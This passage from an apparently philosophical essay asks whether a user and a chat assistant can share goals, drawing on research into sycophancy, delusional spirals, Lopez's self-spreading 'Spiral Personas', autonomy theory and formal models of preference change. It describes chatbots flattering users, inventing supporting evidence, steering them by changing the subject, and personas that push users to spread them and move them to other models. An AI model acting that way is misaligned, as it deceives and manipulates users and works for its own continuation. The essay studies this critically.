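The pair's enthusiasm for the archive still need not be a goal. A pair with the same habits that started at −0.1 would settle at −0.86 and be just as firmly against the archive. Even the enthusiastic pair would end up there if something pushed it below zero. Like the ball in the bowl, the pair also has only one way to recover, which in its case is another round of praise. If the company releases a less flattering version of the assistant and the 1.5 in the model falls to 0.8, the enthusiasm fades to nothing, and neither party looks for encouragement elsewhere.

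Amplification can still create a goal indirectly. By the tenth evening, the teacher may be so keen that she would find a new website herself if the old one closed. The archive is then her own goal, which she acquired through ordinary influence.

Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti (2026), in *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap*, analyse a similar process for beliefs. They are interested in sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to agree with users and validate what they say even when it is wrong. Their basic equation is

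$$\frac{dH}{dt}=aH-r_2e^{H}+r_1e^{-H}-r_2+r_1$$

$H$ measures the user's conviction as the logarithm of the odds that she has adopted a delusion. It is 0 when she is undecided, positive when she leans towards the delusion and negative when she leans towards the truth. The rates $r_1$ and $r_2$ describe her own tendency to slip into the delusion and to recover from it. The feedback strength, $a$, is how much the chatbot echoes her multiplied by how much she enjoys the flattery.

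When $r_1$ and $r_2$ both equal $r$, the outcome depends on whether $a$ is greater than $2r$. Below that threshold, the user returns to being undecided. Above it, she moves towards one of two stable convictions, and a slight initial leaning determines which. If $r$ is 0.5, the threshold is 1, and the equation gives a final confidence of about 84 per cent at $a=1.5$ and about 90 per cent at $a=2$. Because $a$ is a product, either party can break the loop, so a user who is indifferent to flattery would return to being undecided even with the most sycophantic chatbot.

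Ghosh and colleagues show that strong outside evidence can also free the user from the loop, unless the chatbot selects true facts that suit what she already thinks, in which case the evidence strengthens it. To detect this, they suggest starting several separate conversations while undecided and leaning slightly differently in each. The teacher could tell one fresh session that she is inclined to publish the letters and another that she is inclined to keep them private. If each gave her evidence for the choice she was leaning towards, she would have reason to distrust the encouragement. These results come from mathematics and simulation, not from observing users.

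### Delusional spirals

A delusional spiral is a series of conversations with a chatbot in which someone becomes very confident of an outlandish belief. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) describes Eugene Torres, an accountant with no history of mental illness who began using a chatbot for office tasks. Within weeks he believed he was trapped in a false universe, and on the chatbot's advice he cut ties with his family.

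To test whether this could happen to someone who reasons perfectly from the evidence she receives, they simulated such a user. She is deciding between two claims, one of which is true, and starts out 50 per cent sure of each. In every round she states one of the claims as her opinion, with a probability equal to her confidence in it. The chatbot looks at two pieces of evidence, each with a three in five chance of pointing to the truth, and tells her about one. She then updates her confidence by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability. An impartial chatbot picks a piece of evidence at random and reports it truthfully. A sycophantic one reports whatever best supports the opinion she has just stated, even if it has to make up evidence.

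The user assumes the chatbot is impartial, so a single supporting report raises her confidence in a claim from 50 to 60 per cent. She is then more likely to state that opinion in the next round and receive more support for it. Once she has heard twelve more reports for one claim than for the other, she is over 99 per cent sure of it. Chandra and colleagues call it a catastrophic spiral if she becomes this sure of the false claim within 100 rounds. They simulated 10,000 conversations at each level of sycophancy. Spirals almost never occurred with an impartial chatbot, but they occurred in about half of the conversations with one that was always sycophantic. Even a chatbot that was sycophantic in one reply out of ten produced significantly more spirals than an impartial one.

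Two remedies helped but did not eliminate the spirals. A chatbot that could report only true evidence still caused them by choosing which truths to mention. A user who knew that chatbots can be sycophantic was still vulnerable. For her, spirals became less common again once more than about half of the replies were sycophantic, because she could then recognize the sycophancy.

The sycophantic chatbot only validates each of the user's statements as it comes. As Chandra and colleagues point out, it isn't trying to convince her of anything, and her final belief is an unplanned result of the interaction. Nothing protects that belief, either. With their numbers, a user who had just passed 99 per cent and switched to an impartial chatbot would return to 50 per cent after about 60 reports on average. This is slow only because she has a lot of bad evidence to outweigh.

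The simulated user also has beliefs but no desires. A real user would act on her beliefs. If the assistant's praise convinced the teacher that thousands of strangers were waiting for the next letter, she would have a reason to post it, and posting it would become one of her goals.

*Technological folie à deux* (Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2025) traces sycophancy partly to training. Developers often adjust a model using people's ratings of its replies, and people tend to rate agreement highly. The paper argues that a user's beliefs then shape the chatbot's replies, which strengthen those beliefs, and that neither party alone would produce the resulting risks.

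To illustrate this, Dohnány and colleagues ran 300 short conversations in which OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini played both a worker and a chatbot. Each began with the worker wondering whether colleagues had deliberately left him out of a lunch. The researchers had instructed some of the chatbots to reinforce paranoia. The more paranoid one party's message was, the more paranoid the other's next message tended to be, in both directions. The results show how the model responds to paranoid text, and the researchers acknowledge that this reveals little about how a person would respond.

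*Folie à deux* is an old psychiatric term for a delusion shared by two people. *Rethinking AI Psychosis* (2026) objects that the term is more figurative than accurate when applied to chatbots, because in the classic cases a psychotic person passes a delusion to someone close to them, and a chatbot isn't psychotic. Dohnány and colleagues themselves use words like "belief" for a chatbot only as shorthand for its ability to play a character who has beliefs. The comparison therefore gives no independent reason to think a user and a chatbot share a belief, let alone a goal.

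Much of the persistence may also come from the chatbot. Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, studied the chat logs of 19 people and found that the strongest overall influence was that of the chatbot's earlier messages on its later ones. If the same were true of the teacher's assistant, the archive might continue largely because the assistant kept agreeing with what it had said before.

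### Interactions with a life of their own

Two people meet in a narrow corridor and both step to the same side, then to the other, then back again. Each wants to get past, but for a few seconds their attempts to do so prolong the encounter.

In *Participatory Sense-Making*, De Jaegher and Di Paolo (2007) built a theory of social understanding around interactions of this kind. They belong to the enactive school of cognitive science, which explains thinking through what living creatures do to sustain themselves. They argue that an interaction "can take on a form of autonomy". An interaction is autonomous in the enactive sense if the participants' actions sustain it and it in turn shapes their actions, which is different from a person's capacity to govern her own life. For the interaction to be social, the participants must also remain autonomous themselves. If one of the people in the corridor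 picked the other up and moved him aside, the interaction would no longer be social in this sense.

This comes closer to a joint goal than amplification does, because the interaction, rather than either person's wishes, keeps the encounter going. It is still not a goal, since the encounter ends as soon as one person stands still, and neither tries to restart it.

An argument between a couple is a better candidate. It starts with the washing-up, moves to money once the dishes are done, and then turns to one partner's mother. The argument continues even as its subject changes, so it has some of the flexibility that a goal requires. The teacher and her assistant might similarly move from letters to recipes to old school reports without either intending to keep the archive going. But both cases may have simpler explanations. Each partner may want the last word, and the teacher may just like having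 something to do in the evening.

*Incorporating Machine-Others* (Cuffari, Pérez-Verdugo and Barandiaran, 2026) argues that conversations with language models cannot be participatory sense-making, because that requires two autonomous agents. On the enactive account, an autonomous agent must maintain itself as a distinct individual, have standards of its own by which things can go well or badly for it, and actively regulate its dealings with its surroundings. A bacterium does all of this, but a language model depends on people to keep it running, and the standard that shaped it in training came from its developers. The paper therefore calls the model's output "purpose-structured" but denies that the model has purposes.

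They propose the term "susceptive sense-making" for what happens instead. The interaction resembles a conversation between two people, but only the human takes up the meaning and carries it forward. Some of this is extra work, as when a user tells ChatGPT that she is about to send some files and it writes a long answer before she has sent them, so she has to start again.

The human also meets less resistance than another person would offer. A friend who heard about the archive every evening would eventually get bored, or ask whether the cousins minded. An assistant might raise the cousins too, but it has no boredom or worries of its own. On this view, the archive could feel like something the two have built together, even though only the teacher has a stake in it.

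The objection works against participatory sense-making, but it is less decisive against joint goals. Like the assistant, a homing torpedo depends on people to build and maintain it and has no standards of its own, yet it changes course to reach its target. If that is enough for a goal, a pair could have one even though only one member is autonomous. An enactivist would probably reply that the torpedo's goal is the navy's, and that any goal the assistant seems to have is likewise borrowed from the company or the teacher. That may be right, but the assistant's borrowed habit of suggesting larger audiences could still combine with the teacher's habits to sustain something that neither she nor the company wanted, even though the assistant is not autonomous.

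Cuffari and colleagues also describe how people absorb a chatbot's ways of speaking and responding, though they stress that such long-term effects are still speculative because the technology is so new. Someone who isn't using Claude may still ask herself how Claude would answer an email. After six months, the teacher might spend an evening alone, wonder what the assistant would suggest, and then do that. If this habit kept the archive going through a month without the assistant, the archive would be her goal under the definition used here, although she would be pursuing it partly by imitating the assistant.

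### Personas that seem to recruit

The example so far has been a single pair, the teacher and her assistant. If thousands of pairs exchange prompts and files, some of what they do may spread because it is easily copied and passed on, whether or not anyone wants it to.

The best-known description of something like this is Adele Lopez's essay *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (2025). Lopez investigated reports that chatbots were making people psychotic. She went through what she describes as hundreds if not thousands of possible accounts, mostly on Reddit, and found that psychosis was the exception. More often, a chatbot persona seemed to persuade its user to do things that promoted the persona and others like it.

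In the typical case Lopez describes, a user reports in April 2025 that he has "awakened" an AI, usually in ChatGPT running GPT-4o. In May he introduces it on Reddit with a long manifesto it wrote, and calls the two of them a "dyad". His earlier interests disappear from his account. By June the two have a project, and by July the AI may be writing almost everything he posts. Lopez calls these AI characters Spiral Personas because they so often write about spirals as a symbol of consciousness and unity.

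Many pairs publish "seeds", short prompts meant to bring out a similar persona in other people's chatbots. Lopez tried a few on a later version of ChatGPT, and about half worked. Others make "spores", files that describe one persona in enough detail to recreate it in a new conversation or in another company's model. Some pairs start forums and websites, write manifestos that they hope will end up in the training data of future models, or campaign for AI rights.

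If the descriptions are accurate, the pairs had a goal and were not just drifting, because they found another way when something blocked them. Moderators of ordinary forums soon removed the posts, and the pairs often responded by creating forums of their own. Many also moved a persona to a different model, frequently at the AI's suggestion.

It is less clear whose goal it was. Lopez attributes it to the persona, because most large models could continue a persona that had begun in GPT-4o. She also thinks most of the users would not have started such a project themselves. But a user who regards a persona as a friend or lover has his own reason to save it. Lopez also found a few personas that opposed the spiral movement, and she thought these were just mirroring their users.

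Her method makes it hard to decide between these explanations. She found people through their public posts, so her search would have missed a persona that encouraged its user to keep a private diary. This could explain why recruiting others seemed so common, even if it is rare among people who form attachments to chatbots. She had very few transcripts, so she usually couldn't see who first suggested a project, and she judged who had written a post by its style. The users also read each other's posts, so if hundreds of them wrote about spirals, some had probably copied the idea from other people and brought it to their own chatbots.

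The account histories do provide some evidence of change over time, since they include people's earlier posts. Lopez found almost nothing matching the pattern before January 2025 and a sharp increase around the start of April. She suspects that an update to ChatGPT in late March caused the increase, while users often credited a feature released in April that let ChatGPT remember past chats. The timing suggests that the software contributed, but it is equally consistent with the model becoming more flattering and with personas having aims of their own.

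### Text that spreads

*Persona Parasitology*, a response to Lopez, agrees that the comparison with parasites is useful but argues that the parasite is a pattern of information, not the persona. This pattern gets copied and can affect both people and models. A user who hands out seeds is clearly not what is being copied, and the essay argues that the AI isn't either. The persona is more like a symptom, as a cough is a symptom of a virus that spreads through coughing.

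This adds a fifth candidate for the owner of a goal, besides the user, the AI, the developer and the pair. Suppose the teacher's assistant writes a prompt called "Start your own family archive" and she posts it for her readers. Some of them edit it before passing it on, so that one version ends with the line "Invite your readers to do the same" and another doesn't. If 100 people start with each version, and the number of copies is multiplied each month by 1.5 for the first and 0.9 for the second, then after six months there will be about 1,139 copies of the first and 53 of the second. Nearly all the surviving archives would come from the version with the invitation, even if none of the people or assistants involved cared about recruiting anyone.

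*Persona Parasitology* suggests that a persona could be sincerely kind and cooperative and still be part of a pattern that spreads aggressively at its users' expense. For example, the teacher's assistant could be honest and considerate in every reply while the prompt it wrote caused many other families' private letters to be posted online.

The pattern itself probably doesn't have a goal. A single copy of a prompt can't switch methods when something blocks it. If forums started deleting every post that contained the word "archive", the copies that used it would disappear and those that said "scrapbook" would replace them. The copies as a group would seem to have found a way around the ban, much as bacteria seem to find a way around an antibiotic, but only if a suitable variant already existed or someone happened to produce one. If the teacher or her assistant reads about the ban and deliberately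 changes the word, one of them is doing what a goal-seeker does, and we no longer need to attribute the goal to the text.

*Persona Parasitology* recognises this difficulty. It says the comparison could fail because language models have something like reasoning, whereas biological parasites do not plan. It also notes that people can remix texts much more freely than nature can recombine genes, and that companies can change or withdraw the models the patterns depend on.

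The essay bases its predictions on an analogy with parasites. A parasite that depends on long contact with its host usually does better if the host stays fairly healthy, while one that can survive outside the host can do more harm and still spread. Similarly, a persona in a long private relationship should be relatively harmless. One that gets its user to post constantly should be worse, and patterns that spread through training data could be worst of all, because the user only has to upload the text once. The essay predicts that distinct strains will appear for these different routes. If the phenomenon still looks uniform in late 2026, that would be evidence against strong selection, according to the essay, although a small number of users might not provide enough generations for the strains to separate.

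A reader's comment on the essay offers an explanation that doesn't treat the personas as parasites. Vague spiritual language keeps some people talking for a very long time, so a company that trains its model to hold users' attention or earn their approval may end up with a model that produces such language whenever a conversation heads in that direction. The personas would then resemble each other because they share that training. Any goal involved would be the developer's goal of getting attention, and the spirals would be a side effect.

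### Users who believe what they post

A critic can give an even simpler account: the users are spreading ideas they believe. Someone who thinks that his AI is conscious and that companies are mistreating it has good reason to campaign for its rights and to tell other people how to have the same experience. People have long done this for religions, diets and political parties, and we can explain their behavior without attributing goals to the pamphlets they hand out. Lopez accepts part of this account, saying that campaigning for AI rights usually fits values the user already had.

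The critic still has to explain how the users came to believe these things. If a chatbot persuaded them, the goal is theirs and they acquired it through influence, as with the teacher who became keen on the archive after ten evenings of praise. If they were already looking for something like it, the chatbot may only have given them words for it. According to Mehta and colleagues, some researchers similarly think that users' delusions would have developed in much the same way whatever the chatbot said. Radio and television have also supplied the content of people's delusions without necessarily causing them.

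Belief and selection can both be part of the explanation, and neither requires the text to want anything. A chain letter that promises good luck gets copied because some people believe it, and of all the letters written, the ones still circulating are the ones people found easiest to believe and pass on. Belief explains why a particular person posts a seed, and selection explains why so many of the seeds in circulation look alike.

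Selection makes the process harder to stop. If the archive prompt existed only in the teacher's folder, she could end the process by deleting the assistant's notes. Once a thousand other archives have the same prompt at the bottom of the page, she could delete everything and still pick up the prompt again from one of her readers.

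## Which goals are the user's own

We need a standard for what the teacher's goals are before we can call the archive distinct from them, however it came about. Philosophers of autonomy, a person's capacity to govern her life by her own goals, have proposed several standards, which lead to different conclusions about her case.

Whether a person has a goal is a different question from whether it is truly their own. A smoker who drives across town at midnight for cigarettes has the goal of getting them, even if he hates having that goal. If we decide that the goal isn't truly his own, it doesn't follow that it belongs to the tobacconist, or to the two of them together. Similarly, the archive doesn't become a joint goal just because the teacher would disown it. If she would pursue it by herself, she still has that goal under the definition used here, though she may wish she didn't.

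A goal might count as the teacher's own because she wanted it before she met the assistant, because she wants it now, because she endorses it when she thinks about it, or because she would endorse it even if she knew how the wish arose. Three invented versions of her in July show how these standards come apart:

- The contented teacher wants the archive, is glad that she wants it, and would still be glad after rereading six months of chats.
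- The dismayed teacher is just as glad, but she has forgotten most of the chats. If she reread them, she would see that the assistant praised every step towards a larger audience and changed the subject whenever she mentioned the booklet, and she would be dismayed.
- The trapped teacher has come to dislike the archive. She decides every Sunday to give it up, and every Monday at nine she opens the laptop again.

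| Is the archive her own goal? | Contented | Dismayed | Trapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| She wanted it in January | No | No | No |
| She wants it now | Yes | Yes | In a sense |
| She endorses it on reflection | Yes | Yes | No |
| She would endorse it if she knew how the wish arose | Yes | No | No |

### Before the assistant and now

The main reason to go by the teacher's wishes in January is that she hadn't yet met the assistant, so it can't have influenced them. But this standard excludes any goal she has formed since then. If she had got the idea of a public archive from her sister, or from an exhibition of wartime letters, it would still not count as hers. The standard would also make joint goals far too easy to find, since most married couples do something that neither of them cared about before they met.

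It may not be clear what she wanted in January, either. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) divides preferences into four layers: immediate wants, practical goals, longer-term commitments such as identities, and abstract values. The teacher's practical goal has changed from a booklet to an archive, but her commitment to her family may be the same. The paper also reviews evidence that people partly construct their preferences as they express them. After a choice, for example, people tend to like the chosen option more and the rejected one less than they did before, mostly when their initial preferences were weak or uncertain. If the teacher had only a vague idea of the format she wanted, agreeing to one public post in February could have made her keener on the next.

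Judging her goals by what she wants now treats her as the authority on her own life, but it also makes any successful influence acceptable. If the assistant flattered her into wanting the archive, the archive counts as her goal because she now wants it. This standard also doesn't settle the case of the trapped teacher, who wants to post, in the sense that this desire moves her to act, but also wants to stop.

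### Endorsement on reflection

Harry Frankfurt's *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971) addresses this kind of conflict. A first-order desire is a desire to do something. A second-order volition is a desire that a particular first-order desire move you to act. Frankfurt's unwilling addict wants the drug but also wants that desire not to move him to act, so when he takes the drug, his will is not the will he wants. The trapped teacher is like him, so on this account the archive is not her own goal, although she works on it every evening.

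Frankfurt called someone with no second-order volitions a wanton. A wanton acts on his strongest desire and has no view about which desire that should be. The teacher isn't a wanton, because she cares deeply about what sort of person she is. But she could be like one about the archive if she posts just because it is nine o'clock and has never asked herself whether she wants to be someone who does this. On Frankfurt's account, she would then neither endorse nor reject the archive as a goal. A joint goal is also most plausible in this case.

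Gerald Dworkin applied a similar idea to autonomy. In an early version of his theory, a person is autonomous if she identifies with her desires and nothing has influenced this identification in a way that makes it alien to her. Frankfurt's theory lacks the second condition, and the main objection to it is that influence can produce endorsement too. Hyun (1999), in *Individual Autonomy and Authenticity*, argues that appealing to higher levels of desire can never guarantee autonomy, because indoctrination or manipulation may have produced those desires as well. An assistant that told the teacher every week that she is someone who shares things with the world could give her both the wish to post and the wish to be moved by that wish. Asking whether she endorses the second wish raises the same problem, because the assistant could have produced that endorsement too.

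Her feeling that the archive is hers would not settle whether it is. Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023) point out in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* that people feel they intended almost any goal they choose, and that this feeling doesn't help them tell whether someone else shaped the goal without their knowledge.

Frankfurt allowed that causes can matter somewhat. In a passage quoted in philosophy notes from Pomona College, he wrote that a person can feel unfree even when the two levels of desire agree, if he realises that their agreement is "not his own doing but only a happy chance". The dismayed teacher might feel this on reading the chats. In later work, however, Frankfurt held that it doesn't matter how someone came to identify with a desire, as long as she does. Dworkin's condition can explain what is wrong in the teacher's case, but only once we know which influences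 make an identification alien.

### How the wish arose

John Christman tried to answer that question. According to Quante (2012), in *Autonomous by default*, he started from Frankfurt's and Dworkin's theories and added conditions on how a person acquired her beliefs and desires. The main condition, which Mele quotes in *History and Personal Autonomy*, is that she did not resist the development of the desire while attending to it, or would not have resisted if she had attended to it. Christman also requires that nothing interfered with her ability to reflect, and that her reflection was minimally rational and free of self-deception.

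The contented teacher meets these conditions and the dismayed teacher probably doesn't, though that depends on what dismays her. She might be embarrassed by how lonely she sounded in February, or by how many evenings she spent on captions, without wishing that anything had gone differently. Christman's test is whether she would have resisted the growing wish for an archive if she had noticed how the assistant was encouraging it.

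Christman's account and Frankfurt's can differ on the trapped teacher. Suppose she fully understood how her enthusiasm was growing in the spring, was pleased about it, and began to dislike the archive only in June. On a strict reading of Christman's original conditions, her desire to post is autonomous because she did not resist it while it was developing, but on Frankfurt's account it isn't, because she now wants it to stop moving her. Christman later required that a person not feel alienated from the desire when she considers how it arose, which brings the two accounts closer together.

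An obvious objection is that every preference has a history of influence. The teacher learned to value family letters from somebody, and as a child she was in no position to resist. Christman can reply that his conditions exclude only influence that she would have resisted. But *Autonomy and History* argues that historical requirements are still too demanding, because many autonomous desires did not have a proper origin. It also finds Mikhail Valdman's alternative too demanding. On his view, a desire's origins don't matter, but the person must have deliberately decided that it is worth keeping and acting on. A grandmother's wish to see her grandchildren seems to be her own, although she probably never deliberately decided that it was worth having.

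The teacher's judgment of the chats may also depend on which values she holds when she reads them. The teacher as she was in January might be horrified, but by July, after six months with the assistant, she might find its persistence charming. If the assistant has changed what she objects to, asking her to judge the history will not reveal its influence. A historical standard therefore requires deciding which of her values to use, the same decision that made it hard to choose between January and July.

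### Other people's power over her

The theories so far look at the teacher's desires and how she came by them. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, critics say the ideal of autonomy promotes a picture of people that overlooks their relationships and their dependence on each other. Most philosophers of autonomy have replied that people can have social ties and still decide their own course of action. Relational accounts go further and build relationships into the theory of autonomy. Catriona Mackenzie and Natalie Stoljar, who edited the collection *Relational Autonomy* (2000), use the term for a family of views that start from the fact that people are socially embedded. On some of these views, people need certain relationships to develop the ability to reflect, while on others a person's standing among other people is part of her autonomy.

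Marina Oshana defends a view of the latter kind. She holds that someone whose choices are in another person's power is not autonomous, even if she is content and has thought carefully about it. Dworkin disagreed, allowing that an autonomous person could be a slave if she wanted to live at another's command.

On a relational account, the teacher's circumstances matter. She may have friends who would tell her that the archive is taking over, or only the assistant to discuss it with. The letters may be in a folder she can copy to another service, or in a format only the company's software can open. Suppose the trapped teacher keeps going only because the assistant has the only index to 900 letters and she would lose it if she cancelled her subscription. On Oshana's view, this dependence directly reduces her autonomy, whereas for Frankfurt it matters only through its effect on which desire moves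 her.

A relational account like Oshana's assesses the person's situation more than any one of her desires. If the company has too much power over the teacher, she lacks autonomy whether she is working on the archive or on the booklet she wanted all along. So a relational account might explain why she should worry about the assistant without showing that the archive is anyone else's goal.

The main objection to a relational account of autonomy concerns people who choose dependence. A nun who takes a vow of obedience after years of thought gives others authority over where she lives and what work she does. A relational account may have to deny that she is autonomous, and she could reasonably find that insulting. An elderly teacher who has decided to let the assistant plan her evenings could say the same. A defender can reply that autonomy isn't the only good thing in life, and that the nun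 has wisely given some of it up. This reply is consistent, but it makes a lack of autonomy a much weaker reason to interfere.

### When an AI can change what someone values

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, turn the choice between earlier and later wishes into a formal problem. Researchers usually model an AI system's task as a Markov decision process. The system is in some state, takes an action that leads to another state, and receives a reward from a fixed reward function that represents what people want. Carroll and colleagues let the reward function change. Their dynamic-reward version is

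$$M=\langle \mathcal{S},\Theta,\mathcal{A},\mathcal{T},R_\theta\rangle$$

$\mathcal{S}$ is the set of world states, $\mathcal{A}$ the set of actions, and $\Theta$ the set of the person's possible cognitive states. A cognitive state $\theta$ includes anything that affects how she evaluates things, such as her beliefs and moods, and $R_\theta$ is her reward function in that state. The transition function $\mathcal{T}(s_{t+1},\theta_{t+1}\mid s_t,\theta_t,a_t)$ gives the probability of the next world state and cognitive state, given the current ones and the action taken. An action can therefore change her reward function as well as the world.

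In an invented example, the teacher first values an evening's work on the booklet at 10 and an evening's work on the archive at 2. If the assistant leaves her alone, these values stay the same. If it steers her to the archive, they become 3 and 12:

| | Booklet | Archive |
|---|---|---|
| Her values at first | 10 | 2 |
| Her values after the steering | 3 | 12 |

By her initial values, the assistant should leave her alone, because 10 is more than 2. By her final values it should steer her, because 12 is more than 3. Carroll and colleagues call such a case normatively ambiguous, meaning that no way for the AI to act is best by every set of values the person could come to have. They compare eight objectives that a designer could give the AI, which would treat the teacher as follows:

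| Objective | Whose values count | What the AI does |
|---|---|---|
| Initial reward | Hers at the start | Leaves her alone |
| Natural shifts | Those she would have had without the AI | Leaves her alone |
| Constrained real-time | Hers at each moment, but the AI may not alter how they develop | Leaves her alone |
| Myopic | Hers now, for the next step only | Leaves her alone |
| ParetoUD | All that she could come to have | Leaves her alone |
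| Real-time | Hers at each moment | Steers her if the project is long enough |
| Final reward | Hers at the end | Steers her |
| Privileged | One set that the designer picks | Depends on the choice |

With the real-time objective, the result depends on how far ahead the AI plans. If it steers her, she values the first evening at 2 and each later one at 12. Over $n$ evenings, steering is better if

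$$2+12(n-1)>10n, \quad\text{that is, if}\quad n>5$$

So even an AI that plans for a single week would steer her. Carroll and colleagues argue that this objective is similar to the one developers use when they train recommender systems to maximise clicks over time. They consider the usual way of training chatbots on people's ratings closer to the final-reward objective, since people rate a reply after it has affected them.

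The final-reward objective also compares the 12 she gives the archive after steering with the 10 she gives the booklet if left alone. This assumes that a unit of value means the same to both versions of her. If six months of enthusiastic conversation had only taught her to give higher numbers, the AI would count that as an improvement.

Optimising her initial values also has problems, because an AI that does so can lock her into wishes she would have outgrown. Carroll and colleagues give the example of a therapy chatbot that learns what Charlie wants while he still endorses unhealthy patterns of thought, and then encourages them. Serving initial values can even involve changing the person. In an example they adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man named Derek has a great ambition to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. An AI that served his original ambition would push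 him to become a poet and remain one, however miserable he was.

Carroll and colleagues propose ParetoUD to avoid choosing between versions of a person. "UD" stands for unambiguous desirability, which requires a way of acting to be at least as good as doing nothing by every set of values the person could come to have. Among those that pass, the AI picks one for which any alternative that is better by some values is worse by others. Steering the teacher fails this test because, by her initial values, it replaces something worth 10 with something worth 2. But suppose the assistant could suggest a booklet with a single web page of letters, worth 11 by her initial values and 5 by her later ones. The assistant may suggest this because it is better than the plain booklet by both sets of values. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that such options will often not exist, in which case the AI will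 do nothing.

They also show that the mathematics alone can't settle which influence is acceptable. In one of their examples, an AI can turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist who then wants more conspiracy theories. They point out that the influence can seem welcome in another story with the same numbers. The teacher's numbers would also fit a woman whose friend drags her to a choir that she ends up loving. These cases differ in how the change happened, which is what a historical account of autonomy examines.

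The model is also hard to fit with Frankfurt's theory. Carroll and colleagues say that it can only indirectly express a person's preference about being influenced, through how the person values the results. The trapped teacher's objection to her own desire is a preference about which desires should move her, so a fuller model would let her reward functions evaluate changes from one reward function to another.

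### Limits on change

Kanwal and Tran accept that AI systems will influence people's preferences, but try to limit how. They would let a system pursue its estimate of a person's well-being only within certain constraints. For example, it must not create conflict between the layers of her preferences or make her factual beliefs less accurate. An assistant that falsely told the teacher that thousands of people were waiting for the next letter would break the rule about beliefs.

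Another constraint requires that she endorse what happened, judged by her preferences at the end. Taken alone, this would be as easy to satisfy through influence as the final-reward objective. A further constraint therefore bounds the influence. Let $\theta_t$ be her preferences at time $t$, $\pi$ the way the AI acts, and $\pi_0$ a baseline for comparison. The AI's influence at $t$ is the distance $d$ between the preferences we would expect in the two cases, and the total must stay within a budget $B$:

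$$\sum_{t=0}^{T} d\big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\theta_t],\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[\theta_t]\big)\le B$$

In the booklet example, steering lowers one value by 7 and raises the other by 10, so the distance is 17 if we simply add the changes. Because the formula adds up the distance at every step, she uses another 17 units of the budget every evening that the change lasts. A craze that is over in a week would use far less of the budget than a lifelong love of history, which seems backwards. Kanwal and Tran also cap the distance at each step, which they describe as a limit on the speed of change. As written, the cap limits how far she can ever be from the baseline, however slowly she gets there.

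An assistant's measured influence depends on the baseline it is compared with. Kanwal and Tran suggest that the baseline might be minimal intervention in some settings and a human tutor in education. If a human archivist would also have talked the teacher into publishing, the assistant's influence could be close to zero compared with the archivist's but large compared with minimal intervention. They say that such choices are partly moral, and that no intervention is an inadequate baseline when someone's existing preferences reflect addiction or discrimination.

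Mitelut and colleagues want AI systems to protect a person's options as well as satisfy her wishes. Their measure of agency is a sum over the goals available to her, with each goal $g_i$ valued by how much it would contribute to her long-term well-being and how able she is to achieve it:

$$F_t=\sum_i f(g_{i,t})$$

With the invented numbers as these values, the teacher starts with 12 and has 15 after the steering, so she seems to have gained agency even though the booklet now means little to her. Mitelut and colleagues noticed that a gain in one goal could hide a loss in another, so they multiply the value of any goal that has become less valuable by a factor $\zeta$. If $\zeta$ is −1, the steered teacher scores $-3+12=9$, which is worse than leaving her alone. But the factor applies to the value that remains. If the booklet had become worthless to her, it would contribute 0 and the total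 would rise to 12, so the AI would do better to destroy an option than to damage it. A penalty based on the amount lost would avoid this.

Their simulations show how little steering may be needed. A simulated person repeatedly chose among four actions that were equally rewarding in the long run, while random outside influences changed how much she valued each one. Over 10,000 steps, she kept choosing all four at similar rates. The researchers then added an AI that recommended whichever action seemed most valuable to her and made her value it slightly more, by about a two-hundredth of the size of the random influence. She ended up choosing only one action. Such small pushes can have this effect because they add up, while random ones mostly cancel out. After 10,000 random steps of one unit, you are typically about 100 units from where you started, while 10,000 nudges of a two-hundredth of a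 unit in one direction move you 50 units.

An AI with access only to her starting values still narrowed her choices, though less, and a hard limit on how far it could shift a value protected those choices. The simulation leaves out boredom and complaints from family, so we can't use it to estimate how quickly a real person's options would narrow. But it does show that an assistant's suggestions could matter over 180 evenings without being pushy.

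### Can we separate counsel from manipulation?

All of these proposals need some way of telling good influence from bad. *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, a 2026 post, argues that there may not be a principled one. A person's goals are underdetermined and other people can change them, so it is very hard to say what distinguishes changing them by counsel from changing them by manipulation. (What makes manipulation wrong is a further question.)

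According to the post, our intuitive distinction depends on a mistaken picture of free will, in which a free choice begins with the person and has no earlier causes. If someone tricks Ahmed into pressing a button, we trace the act to the trickster's will and call it manipulation. But all desires have earlier causes, and the better an AI can predict a person, the harder it is to see any of her choices as starting with her. Our choice of words also depends on whether we like the result. The teacher's sister might say the assistant inspired her, while the cousin whose divorce papers it posted would say it manipulated her.

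The post goes through several replacements for the intuitive picture:

- We could compare what the person wants with what she would have wanted if the AI had done nothing. But plain facts change what people want. If the assistant correctly tells the teacher that printing the booklet will cost £900, she may prefer a website.
- We could ask whether the AI is moving her towards what she would conclude after unlimited reflection. The post takes this idea seriously but doubts that such reflection has a definite result, and it offers no way of training an AI to follow it.
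- We could require that the AI not care what she ends up wanting. This fits our intuitions well, but an AI can't explain something difficult without trying to get the listener to understand it, and what people believe affects what they want.

It also warns against judging influence in hindsight, because a successfully brainwashed person is glad to have been brainwashed. This is a serious problem for any standard that relies on the values a person ends up with, including Kanwal and Tran's requirement of endorsement.

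One commenter suggested that there might be a principled distinction between influence and manipulation. An intelligent system that divides problems into smaller ones must stop the parts working on them from overwriting each other's goals, or it would never finish anything complicated. The way it does this could be a natural model for influence without manipulation. The reply was that human minds don't have separate parts in this sense, since a person working on a small task usually keeps the larger purpose in mind.

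The post is about what to build into future AI systems that might be far better than people at finding loopholes, and for that purpose a vague concept could be dangerous. A standard for judging what has already happened between a person and an assistant can be less precise, because it can still decide clear cases even if some borderline ones remain unsettled. For example, an assistant that tells the teacher the price of printing her booklet and then waits for her decision is giving her counsel, while one that changes the subject whenever she mentions the booklet is not.

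In intermediate cases, there may be no fact about what she really wanted. If she had never considered who might read the letters, her wish in January was compatible with both a booklet and an archive, so the archive neither fulfilled nor departed from it. We could still find out whether she would keep the archive going without the assistant.

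## Manipulation and who is responsible for it

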